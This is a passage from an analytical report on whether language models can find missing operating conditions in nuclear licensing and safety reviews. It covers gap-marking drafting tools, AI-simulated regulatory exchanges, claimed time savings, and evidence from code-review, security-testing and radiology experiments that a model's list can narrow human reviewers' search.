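| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Citations | 3 | 2 | 5 |

GPT-4o gave a leak limit of 10,500 cubic centimetres per second, but the design document gives 5,500. GPT-5.2 got the number right but did not mention the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down when readings become abnormal. As with the clinical notes, a model can be accurate about what it includes and still leave out something important. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026, described the system and the readings that trigger it. The improvement is large, but it comes from a single section, and the completeness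 score is a rating rather than a count of items checked against a list.

The tool's settings affected what its drafts left out. It cuts the source documents into excerpts and gives the model those that best match the request. When neighbouring excerpts shared no text, the draft covered the reactor building and moved on to the support buildings, but didn't reliably reach the cooling system. At the strictest relevance setting, the draft left out the figures for wind and snow loads, which are operating conditions. The researchers seem to have tried most settings only once, so some of these differences may be chance. Still, an engineer who sees no mention of snow in a model's review can't tell whether the model received the passage and left it out or never received it.

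### A system that marks its own gaps

Another Idaho project tries to make omissions visible. Mandelli, Wang and O'Rear, in *From Data to Evidence*, built a system to draft the safety report for the AGN-201M, a small research reactor at Idaho State University. The report has to follow NUREG-1537, an NRC guide that specifies the topics for each section. The system works as follows:

1. *Split the documents.* A program divides about 140 documents into passages and labels each with its source and page.
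2. *List the required topics.* People write a template for each section, with the topics that the guide requires, hints on where to look, and any systems that this reactor doesn't have.
3. *Search.* The program looks for relevant passages by meaning and by keyword, and merges the two rankings.
4. *Apply evidence thresholds.* It scores how similar the passages are in meaning to each required topic. A topic about a system's description counts as covered at 0.40 or more. The threshold is 0.35 for the value of a parameter, 0.30 for the basis of a design and 0.20 for the result of an analysis. If no passage reaches the minimum, the program flags the topic before any drafting starts.
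5. *Draft and mark.* A language model writes the section from those passages alone and cites them. Where they don't cover a required topic, it inserts a gap marker, which states that the information is not available.
6. *Combine.* The program merges the flags and markers into a list of gaps for the licensing team.
7. *Check the draft.* It flags sentences that resemble none of the passages, and numbers that differ between sections.

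This method is similar to the list-and-check method that worked best on clinical notes, with a regulator's guide as the list, and passing mentions cause the same problem. For example, a passage about the pump's battery taking over from the mains might pass the threshold for the topic "restart after total loss of power", and the model would then have to distinguish the two cases while drafting.

The first run took about 90 minutes. The guide has 53 sections for this reactor, and the model drafted 47 of them. It put 201 gap markers in 28 of those 47 sections (60%). Mandelli and colleagues attribute the gaps to an incomplete collection of documents, and used the markers to decide what else to collect. A marker therefore means only that the program did not find the information in its files, and the reactor's operators may have had it.

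Recall can't be calculated from the 201 markers because nobody independently counted the gaps or checked how many markers were right. In three sections, the model got stuck repeating gap markers, once for more than 180,000 characters. The program removes duplicates from its final list, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the 201 markers were counted before or after that step.

At least one omission seems to have escaped the markers. The AGN-201M has unusual fuel, uranium dioxide embedded in polyethylene, and one section left this out entirely. The researchers found the omission when they reviewed the drafts. The search had returned NRC guidance on other kinds of reactor, so the program may well have treated the topic as covered. They corrected the section by directing the search to the right fuel specifications, which is easy for someone who already knows what the fuel is. (They describe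 two sections with factual errors, but their table of results counts four critical errors.)

### When "not applicable" is wrong

The remaining six sections concern systems that the AGN-201M lacks, such as emergency core cooling. When a template marks a system "not applicable", the program prints a short statement instead of drafting the section. Without a "not applicable" entry, the model tends to describe equipment that doesn't exist. According to one part of the paper, it did so in all six sections until the researchers added the entries, but according to another part, the entries handled these sections from the start.

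The entries solve that problem, but a wrong entry would hide an omission. Suppose the system description mentions a battery, but the person writing the pump template marks battery operation "not applicable" because the pump runs on mains power in a ward. The program would not draft the section, so the model could not insert a marker. The licensing team would see only a short statement that the topic doesn't apply.

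A reviewer could catch this the same way as the applicant's statement about radioactive substances, by comparing the entry with the other documents. A program could also search for evidence against each "not applicable" entry, such as a mention of a battery. Mandelli and colleagues don't describe such a check. They present the entries as a way to prevent invented content, which the trial gave them good reason to worry about.

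They also say the system turns the risk of omitting a required topic from a silent failure into a record people can audit. This is fair for topics in the templates, provided the search doesn't treat a related passage as an answer. The system has no step for finding a condition that the guide leaves out, even one that follows from the design. The guide is likely to be least complete for new kinds of reactor. Dave and colleagues point out that two of the NRC's main sets of licensing rules were designed around large water-cooled reactors, and that applying them to novel designs takes a lot of interpretation.

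### A model that writes the RAI

Dave and his colleagues, most of them at Argonne National Laboratory, simulated a review with two sets of AI agents, one acting for the NRC and the other for an applicant. The invented application was for software that detects faults in equipment for purifying liquid sodium.

In the first exchange, the NRC's agent asked for the software's detection settings. It then asked how quickly the software would detect particular faults, such as a clogged impurity trap or a weakening pump, and whether the applicant had tested the settings with simulated faults. Safety reviewers ought to ask questions like these because they name specific fault conditions. Two rounds of questions and answers took less than two minutes.

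In the second exchange, the NRC's agent asked how the applicant had tested the software. The applicant's agent eventually replied that the formal test reports were unfinished and that nobody independent had checked the preliminary results. The NRC's agent then drafted an RAI for the missing documents, and the process stopped for a human reviewer's approval.

The RAI is sensible, but the applicant's agent had already disclosed the gap. Real applicants can't disclose a condition they have overlooked. The demonstration also used only one scenario, with no list of planted omissions, so it shows that agents can exchange questions in the right format but doesn't measure how many gaps they would find.

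The Argonne researchers used a language model to classify 1,236 real documents from advanced reactor reviews, 69% of which were responses to RAIs. The model classified 95% of the documents as having no "blocking issue", which the researchers take as a sign that agents could settle many of the questions informally. But a blocking issue means something like waiting for NRC guidance or a supplier's data. The responses most often led to a new analysis or a revised section, so many of the questions probably required more than clarification.

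None of these trials measured what share of the human reviewers' RAIs a model also raised on the same application, and no published trial seems to have done so. The closest is a plan to have experts imitate regulators' questions and to measure the AI tools' error rates, described in *AI For Permitting*, slides from the Idaho laboratory's work with Microsoft.

### Time saved is a different measure

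Most of the published figures are about speed. In Graham (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*, the official is Sall, who said in June that the technology was shortening the NRC's reviews. The figures for speed have very different foundations:

| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 208 pages in about a day (Department of Energy) | Measured in one trial |
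| Four to six weeks for people to do the same work (Department of Energy) | A typical figure, not a team doing the task for comparison |
| 53 sections in about 90 minutes (Mandelli and colleagues) | Measured in one run |
| About 50% less work to write a safety analysis (Sinha Roy and colleagues) | Experts' estimate after reading one chapter |
| Up to 50% shorter regulatory reviews (Department of Energy) | A potential saving, attributed to another study |
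| 15 months for a design review instead of 42 (Dave and colleagues) | A projection from the researchers' assumptions |
| Months off NRC reviews (Graham) | An official's statement |

Sinha Roy and colleagues call their 50% saving "demonstrated", but nobody timed the work with and without the tool. The NRC reviewed TerraPower's construction permit application in 18 months instead of the scheduled 27, which the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) attributes to lessons from earlier reviews and disciplined project management. The NRC's *Efficiency in Action* lists AI alongside several other measures, including graded reviews and better scheduling. AI may well have saved time, but these sources don't separate its effect from that of the other factors.

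The Argonne projection starts from a conventional review with 4,000 RAIs, an average of 89 hours of work on each and a labour cost of $250 an hour:

cost = 4,000 × 89 × $250 = $89 million

The researchers then assume that agents would take over 40% to 98% of the work, depending on how hard the question is and how optimistic the scenario is. This reduces the estimated cost to between $21 million and $44 million. The percentages are their own estimates, informed by studies of productivity in other work. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, calls $28 million and 15 months the "current result" and compares them with the $500 million and seven years that NuScale's application took. That cost is 94% lower than NuScale's and 69% lower than the model's own $89 million baseline.

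A bigger problem for the present question is that missed gaps lower the calculated cost. If the NRC's staff overlooked half the gaps and sent only 2,000 RAIs, the cost of a conventional review would fall to $44.5 million without any AI. Months saved are ambiguous for the same reason, since a review can be shorter either because a model found the gaps sooner or because nobody asked about them.

### Objections and the agencies' answers

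Sinha Roy and colleagues, who ran one of the trials, write that invented facts and misread context make it extremely difficult to adopt these models in fields like nuclear energy. They want a standard measure of quality for nuclear documents, since their own evaluation relied on experts' opinions. They also had no finished chapter to compare with, because the approved safety analysis for the test building followed an older template.

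The agencies' main answer is that people remain in charge. The NRC says it does not use AI as a substitute for professional judgement, and the Department of Energy says experts validate what AI produces. Sall told FedScoop that adopting AI too fast would set the NRC back. Expert review is a good safeguard against false statements, because an expert can compare a sentence with its source, but it is weaker against omissions, which the expert still has to think of independently.

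Automated drafting could also encourage people to treat safety documents as paperwork, which was Haddon-Cave's complaint about the Nimrod safety case. An engineer writing the section on power failures may realise that nobody has analysed a restart. Mandelli and colleagues argue instead that human authors can hide missing information behind fluent prose, while gap markers expose it. They are probably right about topics that a guide requires. For a condition that no guide mentions, an engineer writing the section may be a better safeguard than gap markers, though none of these trials compared the two.

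There seem to be no published results from comparable trials by aviation, medical device, rail or UK regulators. The US aviation regulator's roadmap for AI safety covers AI inside aircraft systems, not AI that reviews applications. The closest parallel may be a pilot that the US patent office began in October 2025, in which an AI tool lists up to ten earlier documents relevant to an application before an examiner sees the application. Dave and colleagues mention the pilot but give no results. Examiners also search for earlier documents themselves, so the office could count the documents that examiners found and the tool missed.

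## Whether a model's review helps or narrows the human search

A model that finds some missing conditions can still reduce the total found if the engineer stops looking after reading its list. A safety team therefore can't decide whether to use the model from its recall alone. The team needs to compare how many missing conditions the engineer and the model find together with how many the engineer would find alone.

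Suppose the pump's safety argument omits 20 operating conditions. An engineer working alone finds 12 of them (60%) and a model finds 10 (50%). If they work separately, and the engineer is no better at finding the model's ten than the other ten, they have six in common. Together they find 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, or 80%:

share found = 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8

The gain shrinks as the two lists become more alike:

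| Conditions that both find | Found together | Gain over the engineer alone |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 (80%) | 4 |
| 8 | 14 (70%) | 2 |
| 10 | 12 (60%) | 0 |

Evidence from other fields is mixed on how often people and models miss the same things. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT raised only 10% of the points that human reviewers had made about the same code, and about 40% of its additional points were meaningful. With so little overlap, a model's review could add a lot to a human's. But in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, researchers found six omissions in 50 model-drafted notes, then checked the notes six physicians had written by hand for the same patients. In 21 of 36 cases (58%), the physician had left out the same item. The researchers took this as a sign that the items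 weren't important, but physicians and the model may instead share a blind spot.

### How a model's list could get in the way

So far the engineer hasn't seen the model's list. Siddique, an independent researcher in Canada, has built a mathematical model of what may happen when people do see it. The quality of an analysis is the share of all safety issues that somebody identifies, which is the same as recall. Four effects reduce it:

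- *Framing.* The list suggests what sort of thing counts as a hazard. After reading about broken pump parts, an engineer will think of more broken parts sooner than of an air ambulance. Siddique assumes that 80% of the issues stay within reach.
- *Attention.* Checking the model's items is a bounded task with visible progress, while searching for new ones is open-ended. Siddique assumes that 30% of the effort is left for searching.
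- *Doubt.* An engineer who thinks of a condition that the model didn't list may decide that it can't matter much. Siddique assumes that engineers keep 70% of such findings.
- *Time pressure.* Managers who see a draft appear in minutes shorten the schedule. Siddique assumes that 60% of the time remains.

Multiplying these values gives 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.10, so the engineer would have about a tenth of the usual chance of finding a condition that the model missed. Siddique calls the values illustrative, and nobody has measured them in safety engineering. Multiplying them may also count some of the loss twice, since a shorter schedule is one reason people put less effort into searching.

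### Four ways of dividing the work

In the formulas below, *h* is the share of issues one person finds alone, *m* is the share the model finds alone, and *r* is the 0.10 just calculated.

*Model first.* The person reads the model's list and then looks for more:

share found = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *r* × *h*

With *k* reviewers, the last part, *r* × *h*, becomes 1 − (1 − *r* × *h*)^*k*.

*Independent analyses.* The model and *k* people work separately, and a lead analyst merges the results:

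share found = 1 − *c* × *s* − (1 − *c*) × (1 − *h*)^*k* × (1 − *m*)

Here *c* is how strongly their misses are linked, and *s* is the chance that they all share a blind spot. With one person and *c* = 0, the formula reduces to the one that gave 80% for the pump.

*Clerical help only.* People do all the analysis, and the model formats tables and looks up clauses in standards:

share found = *h* × (1 − *e* × *d*)

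The loss comes from real analysis slipping into the clerical work. This happens with probability *e* and affects a share *d* of the issues.

*Person first.* The person finishes an analysis, then asks the model what is missing:

share found = *h* + (1 − *h*) × *a* × (1 − *v*) × *m*

The person accepts a share *a* of the model's valid suggestions, and *v* is how far the person's list narrows the model's own search.

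| Way of working | Siddique's example (person 85%, model 65%) | The pump (engineer 60%, model 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 85% | 60% |
| Model first | 68% | 53% |
| Independent analyses | 88%, with three people | 80%, with one person and no shared blind spots |
| Clerical help only | 84% | 59% |
| Person first | 90% | 70% |

On these assumptions, reading the model's list first is worse than having no model. In the pump example, the engineer gets ten conditions from the list. The engineer would normally find six of the other ten, but finds fewer than one after reading the list.

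Siddique also derives the condition under which working model-first does no harm:

*m* ≥ *h* × (1 − *r*) ÷ (1 − *r* × *h*)

For a person who finds 85%, the model would have to find 84%. (The paper prints 74%, but that doesn't satisfy its own formula.) The same condition can be written in terms of how much searching the person still does:

*r* ≥ (*h* − *m*) ÷ (*h* × (1 − *m*))

For the pump this is 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or one third. An engineer who keeps a third of the usual ability to find what the model missed will find two of the other ten conditions, which brings the total back to 12. The list helps if the engineer keeps more than a third of that ability and does harm if the engineer keeps less. If the model alone finds more conditions than the engineer alone, its list can't bring the total below what the engineer would find alone, although the two might still find more by working separately.

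Siddique says the qualitative conclusions hold across a wide range of values, but the ranking is less robust. The formula for model-first work includes the cut in time, while the formula for person-first work leaves it out, although the paper says time pressure applies there too. If both people get 60% of the time, person-first work finds 67% in Siddique's example, slightly less than model-first. A hurried person with no model would find only 51%, so the list still helps a lot. With full time for everyone, model-first work still reaches only 70%, so the case against it doesn't depend entirely on the reduced time.

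The model adds almost nothing to the 88% for independent work. On the same formula, three people would score 87.9% with the model and 87.8% without it. For one person and the model, the formula gives 84%, which is less than the 85% the person finds alone. That can't be right, because merging a second list into the first can't remove anything from it. The error arises because the formula adds shared blind spots to the team's misses but doesn't adjust the person's 85% for them. None of the formulas counts false alarms.

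Siddique's framework is useful for showing which quantities matter, and *r* matters most. Its percentages shouldn't be read as predictions.

### Code reviewers who started from a model's list

People who rely too much on automation follow wrong advice and miss problems that the tool didn't flag, according to research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Psychologists call this automation bias, and the second kind of error would hide a missing operating condition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers first found both kinds in settings such as aviation, with systems that did not use AI.

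No published experiment seems to have compared how much engineers find in a hazard analysis or safety review with and without a language model. All eight practitioners in Viger's study had the tool. The closest substitute is an experiment on code review, because the researchers planted the faults and so knew the full list.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 faults in 12 short programs and compared 72 reviews by 29 developers. The developers wrote a third of the reviews unaided, a third starting from a review by GPT-4, and a third starting from a list of every planted fault, which the researchers passed off as a model's work.

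Developers' unaided reviews identified a median of 50% of the planted faults. The reviews that started from GPT-4's also identified a median of 50%, although GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% on average. The developers therefore added roughly 8 of the 58 percentage points that GPT-4 had missed, or 14%. Dividing this by the unaided 50% gives an *r* of about 0.28, which is higher than Siddique's 0.10 but low enough to cancel the benefit of the model's list. If developers and GPT-4 had worked separately and their misses were unrelated, their merged reviews would have contained about 71% of the faults.

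This estimate is rough because it combines a median with an average. The faults that GPT-4 missed may also have been harder for people to find, in which case the list distracted them less than the figure suggests. The experiment was small, and its statistical model is compatible with GPT-4's review having either halved or doubled the odds of finding a fault.

The developers' behaviour supports the idea of narrowing, though. Unaided reviewers together commented on 484 different lines of code. Those who started from GPT-4's review commented on 371, mostly near the lines it had flagged. Their reviews contained more issues (11.8 on average, against 7.7), but the additional ones tended to be minor. They saved no time. Even the developers who received the complete list saved none, because they had to check each item against the code. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the model's review only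 after the reviewer has submitted comments, which is Siddique's person-first arrangement.

GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would probably list more than 42% of the faults. That would make the no-harm condition easier to meet. But people may trust a better model more and search less.

### Security testers with and without a model

A larger, more recent experiment favours the model. In penetration testing, people attack a computer system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 40 testers by experience into 20 pairs and gave each tester eight hours on an identical copy of a network. One tester in each pair could use the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash through Claude Code, a program that lets a language model carry out tasks on a computer.

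The assisted testers averaged 15.3 valid findings, compared with 5.6 for the unaided testers. The assisted tester did better in 18 of the 20 pairs. All 20 assisted testers began by giving the model the overall task, so people can start with the model and still produce many more valid findings than people working without it.

There was some narrowing even so:

| | Assisted group | Unaided group |
|---|---|---|
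| Distinct findings | 104 | 62 |
| Findings that the other group missed | 58 | 16 |
| Testers who got into the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Of the 16 findings that only unaided testers made, ten were of high severity and one was critical. Of the 13 assisted testers who reached the internal network, 12 got in through the same web application. Two unaided testers broke in through a gateway, a route that no assisted tester used successfully. One assisted tester accepted the model's judgement that no options remained and stopped. Another got a similar answer, asked for a broader search, and then reached the internal network.

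The benefit the testers got from the model may not fully carry over to a safety review. The model did much of their work, such as scanning machines and writing attack code, and a tester can see whether an attack has worked. Someone looking for a condition that a pump's safety argument omits has less work to hand over and can't immediately check whether they have succeeded. The convergence is more likely to carry over, so a regulator whose reviewers all use the same model could lose some of the variety that makes it worth having several reviewers.

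### Radiologists and the cancers that software missed

Medical imaging gives more direct evidence about problems that a tool fails to flag. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once without AI and three times with invented AI results. For four patients with lung cancer, the invented result was "normal". The five radiologists in the analysis missed 2.7% of these cancers without AI and between 20.7% and 33.0% with the invented results, depending on how the researchers presented them.

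A study with four patients and five readers is too small to give a precise figure, but an older study of mammograms that Bernstein and colleagues cite found the same pattern. Readers recognised 46% of certain cancers unaided, but only 21% when they used detection software that had missed them. Experience reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, wrong suggestions in another mammogram experiment cut correct ratings from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

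A list of missing conditions that omits the pump's restart may influence an engineer less than a label of "normal" influences a clinician, because the label is an explicit judgment about the patient.

People don't always defer to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), radiologists acted as second readers of mammograms that a colleague or an AI program had already marked. They were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI as an equally wrong one from a colleague. They corrected 19.1% of errors when told whether the first reader was a person or an AI, compared with 13.6% when not told.

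Most of this extra scrutiny went into removing the AI's false alarms. The AI and the human first readers had detected similar shares of the cancers (83.6% and 84.3%). After the second reading, the share was 90.7% when a person had gone first but only 85.2% when the AI had. The second readers also dismissed 13 of the AI's correct marks. A warning to be sceptical of a model's list may therefore help engineers delete bad items without helping them think of missing ones, and may also lead them to delete some good ones.

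Having people and models review separately avoids both problems. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* compared two radiologists' readings of 3,902 head scans with the output of three AI programs. Of the 176 confirmed brain bleeds, both radiologists missed eight that at least one program detected. The researchers didn't re-examine the 3,517 scans that both radiologists and all three programs had called negative, so they couldn't count any bleeds that all five missed.

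### Asking people to search first

According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, asking people to decide before they see a machine's recommendation reduces over-reliance. Explanations from the machine can increase over-reliance, and they reduce it only when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. They are therefore unlikely to help with a hazard list, because checking that the list is complete takes about as much work as writing one.

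The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Finding a condition that is missing from a model's list takes more work than correcting a listed one.

People may not choose the arrangement that protects their own search. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar tried one tool that showed the model's review at the start and another that answered questions on demand. They mostly preferred the review at the start, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

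Tetteh and colleagues try to correct for this within a model-first tool. After each section of its STPA, their program has the model ask the engineer to add, remove or question items, with wording such as "I may have missed hazards related to" a named area. This is better than presenting a finished table, but the model chooses the area, so it can direct the engineer to a gap around power recovery only if it has already identified one as possible.

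### Supervision as a separate skill

Graydon and Lehman object to relying on engineers to catch what a model gets wrong. They argue that supervising a model's output is a different task from analysing a system, and that nobody knows how well people do it. A team can't assume that a model will help just because people make mistakes. The relevant measure is the performance of the complete system, including the people, whose role changes once the model writes the first draft.

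They also doubt the savings, because they consider thinking the hard part of a safety argument, and a tool that saves typing still leaves people to do it. They add that the tool may make this thinking harder to do well and more tempting to cut short. Similarly, Bloomfield (2025) suggests in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* that people may sometimes produce good cases *because* they struggle.

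Graydon and Lehman propose giving people checklists of known defeaters instead. A checklist could also narrow the search, since it too frames the problem and takes time to work through. But a printed checklist clearly wasn't written about this particular pump, so if it omits restarts, people are unlikely to conclude that restarts are safe. A model's list is easier to mistake for a completed search because it is tailored to the pump.

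The argument for using models is that unaided review is poor and expensive. The physicians who checked AI-written messages missed most of the planted omissions, and Nimrod's independent adviser signed without reading the reports. In the security experiment, the assisted group produced 173% more valid findings, and the model fees were about 5% of what the testers were paid.

Someone still has to check the output. Experts in that study judged 411 candidate findings from the assisted testers and rejected about a quarter of them. They also judged 139 from the unaided testers and rejected about a fifth. In a safety review, each rejected item would take time that an engineer could have spent searching.

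Graydon and Lehman are right that supervision is untested in this field, and the code review experiment suggests that their worry is justified. But that worry is mainly a reason not to let the model go first. If an engineer has already finished a careful search, a model's suggestions can only add to it, and Viger's practitioners found the tool especially useful at that point. Engineers may still search less carefully if they know a model will follow them, and Siddique's person-first formula assumes that they won't.

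### Weighing the risks with a bow-tie diagram

In 2025 Diemert, Viger and colleagues proposed a method for documenting and analysing the risks and benefits of using a language model in a given assurance task. The method is based on the bow-tie diagram, a common tool in safety engineering. A standard bow-tie has an unwanted event in the middle, its possible causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with safeguards marked on the lines between them.

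For the pump, the event might be that the review ends without anyone noticing the restart problem. One cause is that the model leaves restarts off its list and the engineer looks no further. A safeguard against this is to have the engineer file her own list before she opens the model's. The consequence is a dose given too early, and a safeguard against that consequence might be a second reviewer who never sees the model's list.

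A diagram like this makes a team write down how it expects the model to do harm, which a general promise that "a person remains in charge" does not. But it covers only the risks that somebody thinks of. For models that generate defeaters, the main risk in Viger's talk is false doubt, and his remedy is to use the model to supplement people's own search, not replace it. For models that work out which parts of a safety case an update affects, he adds the risk that the model will omit a critical part. He doesn't list the risk that people will search less. A team could add that risk to the diagram, but would have to guess how well each safeguard works until someone measures it.
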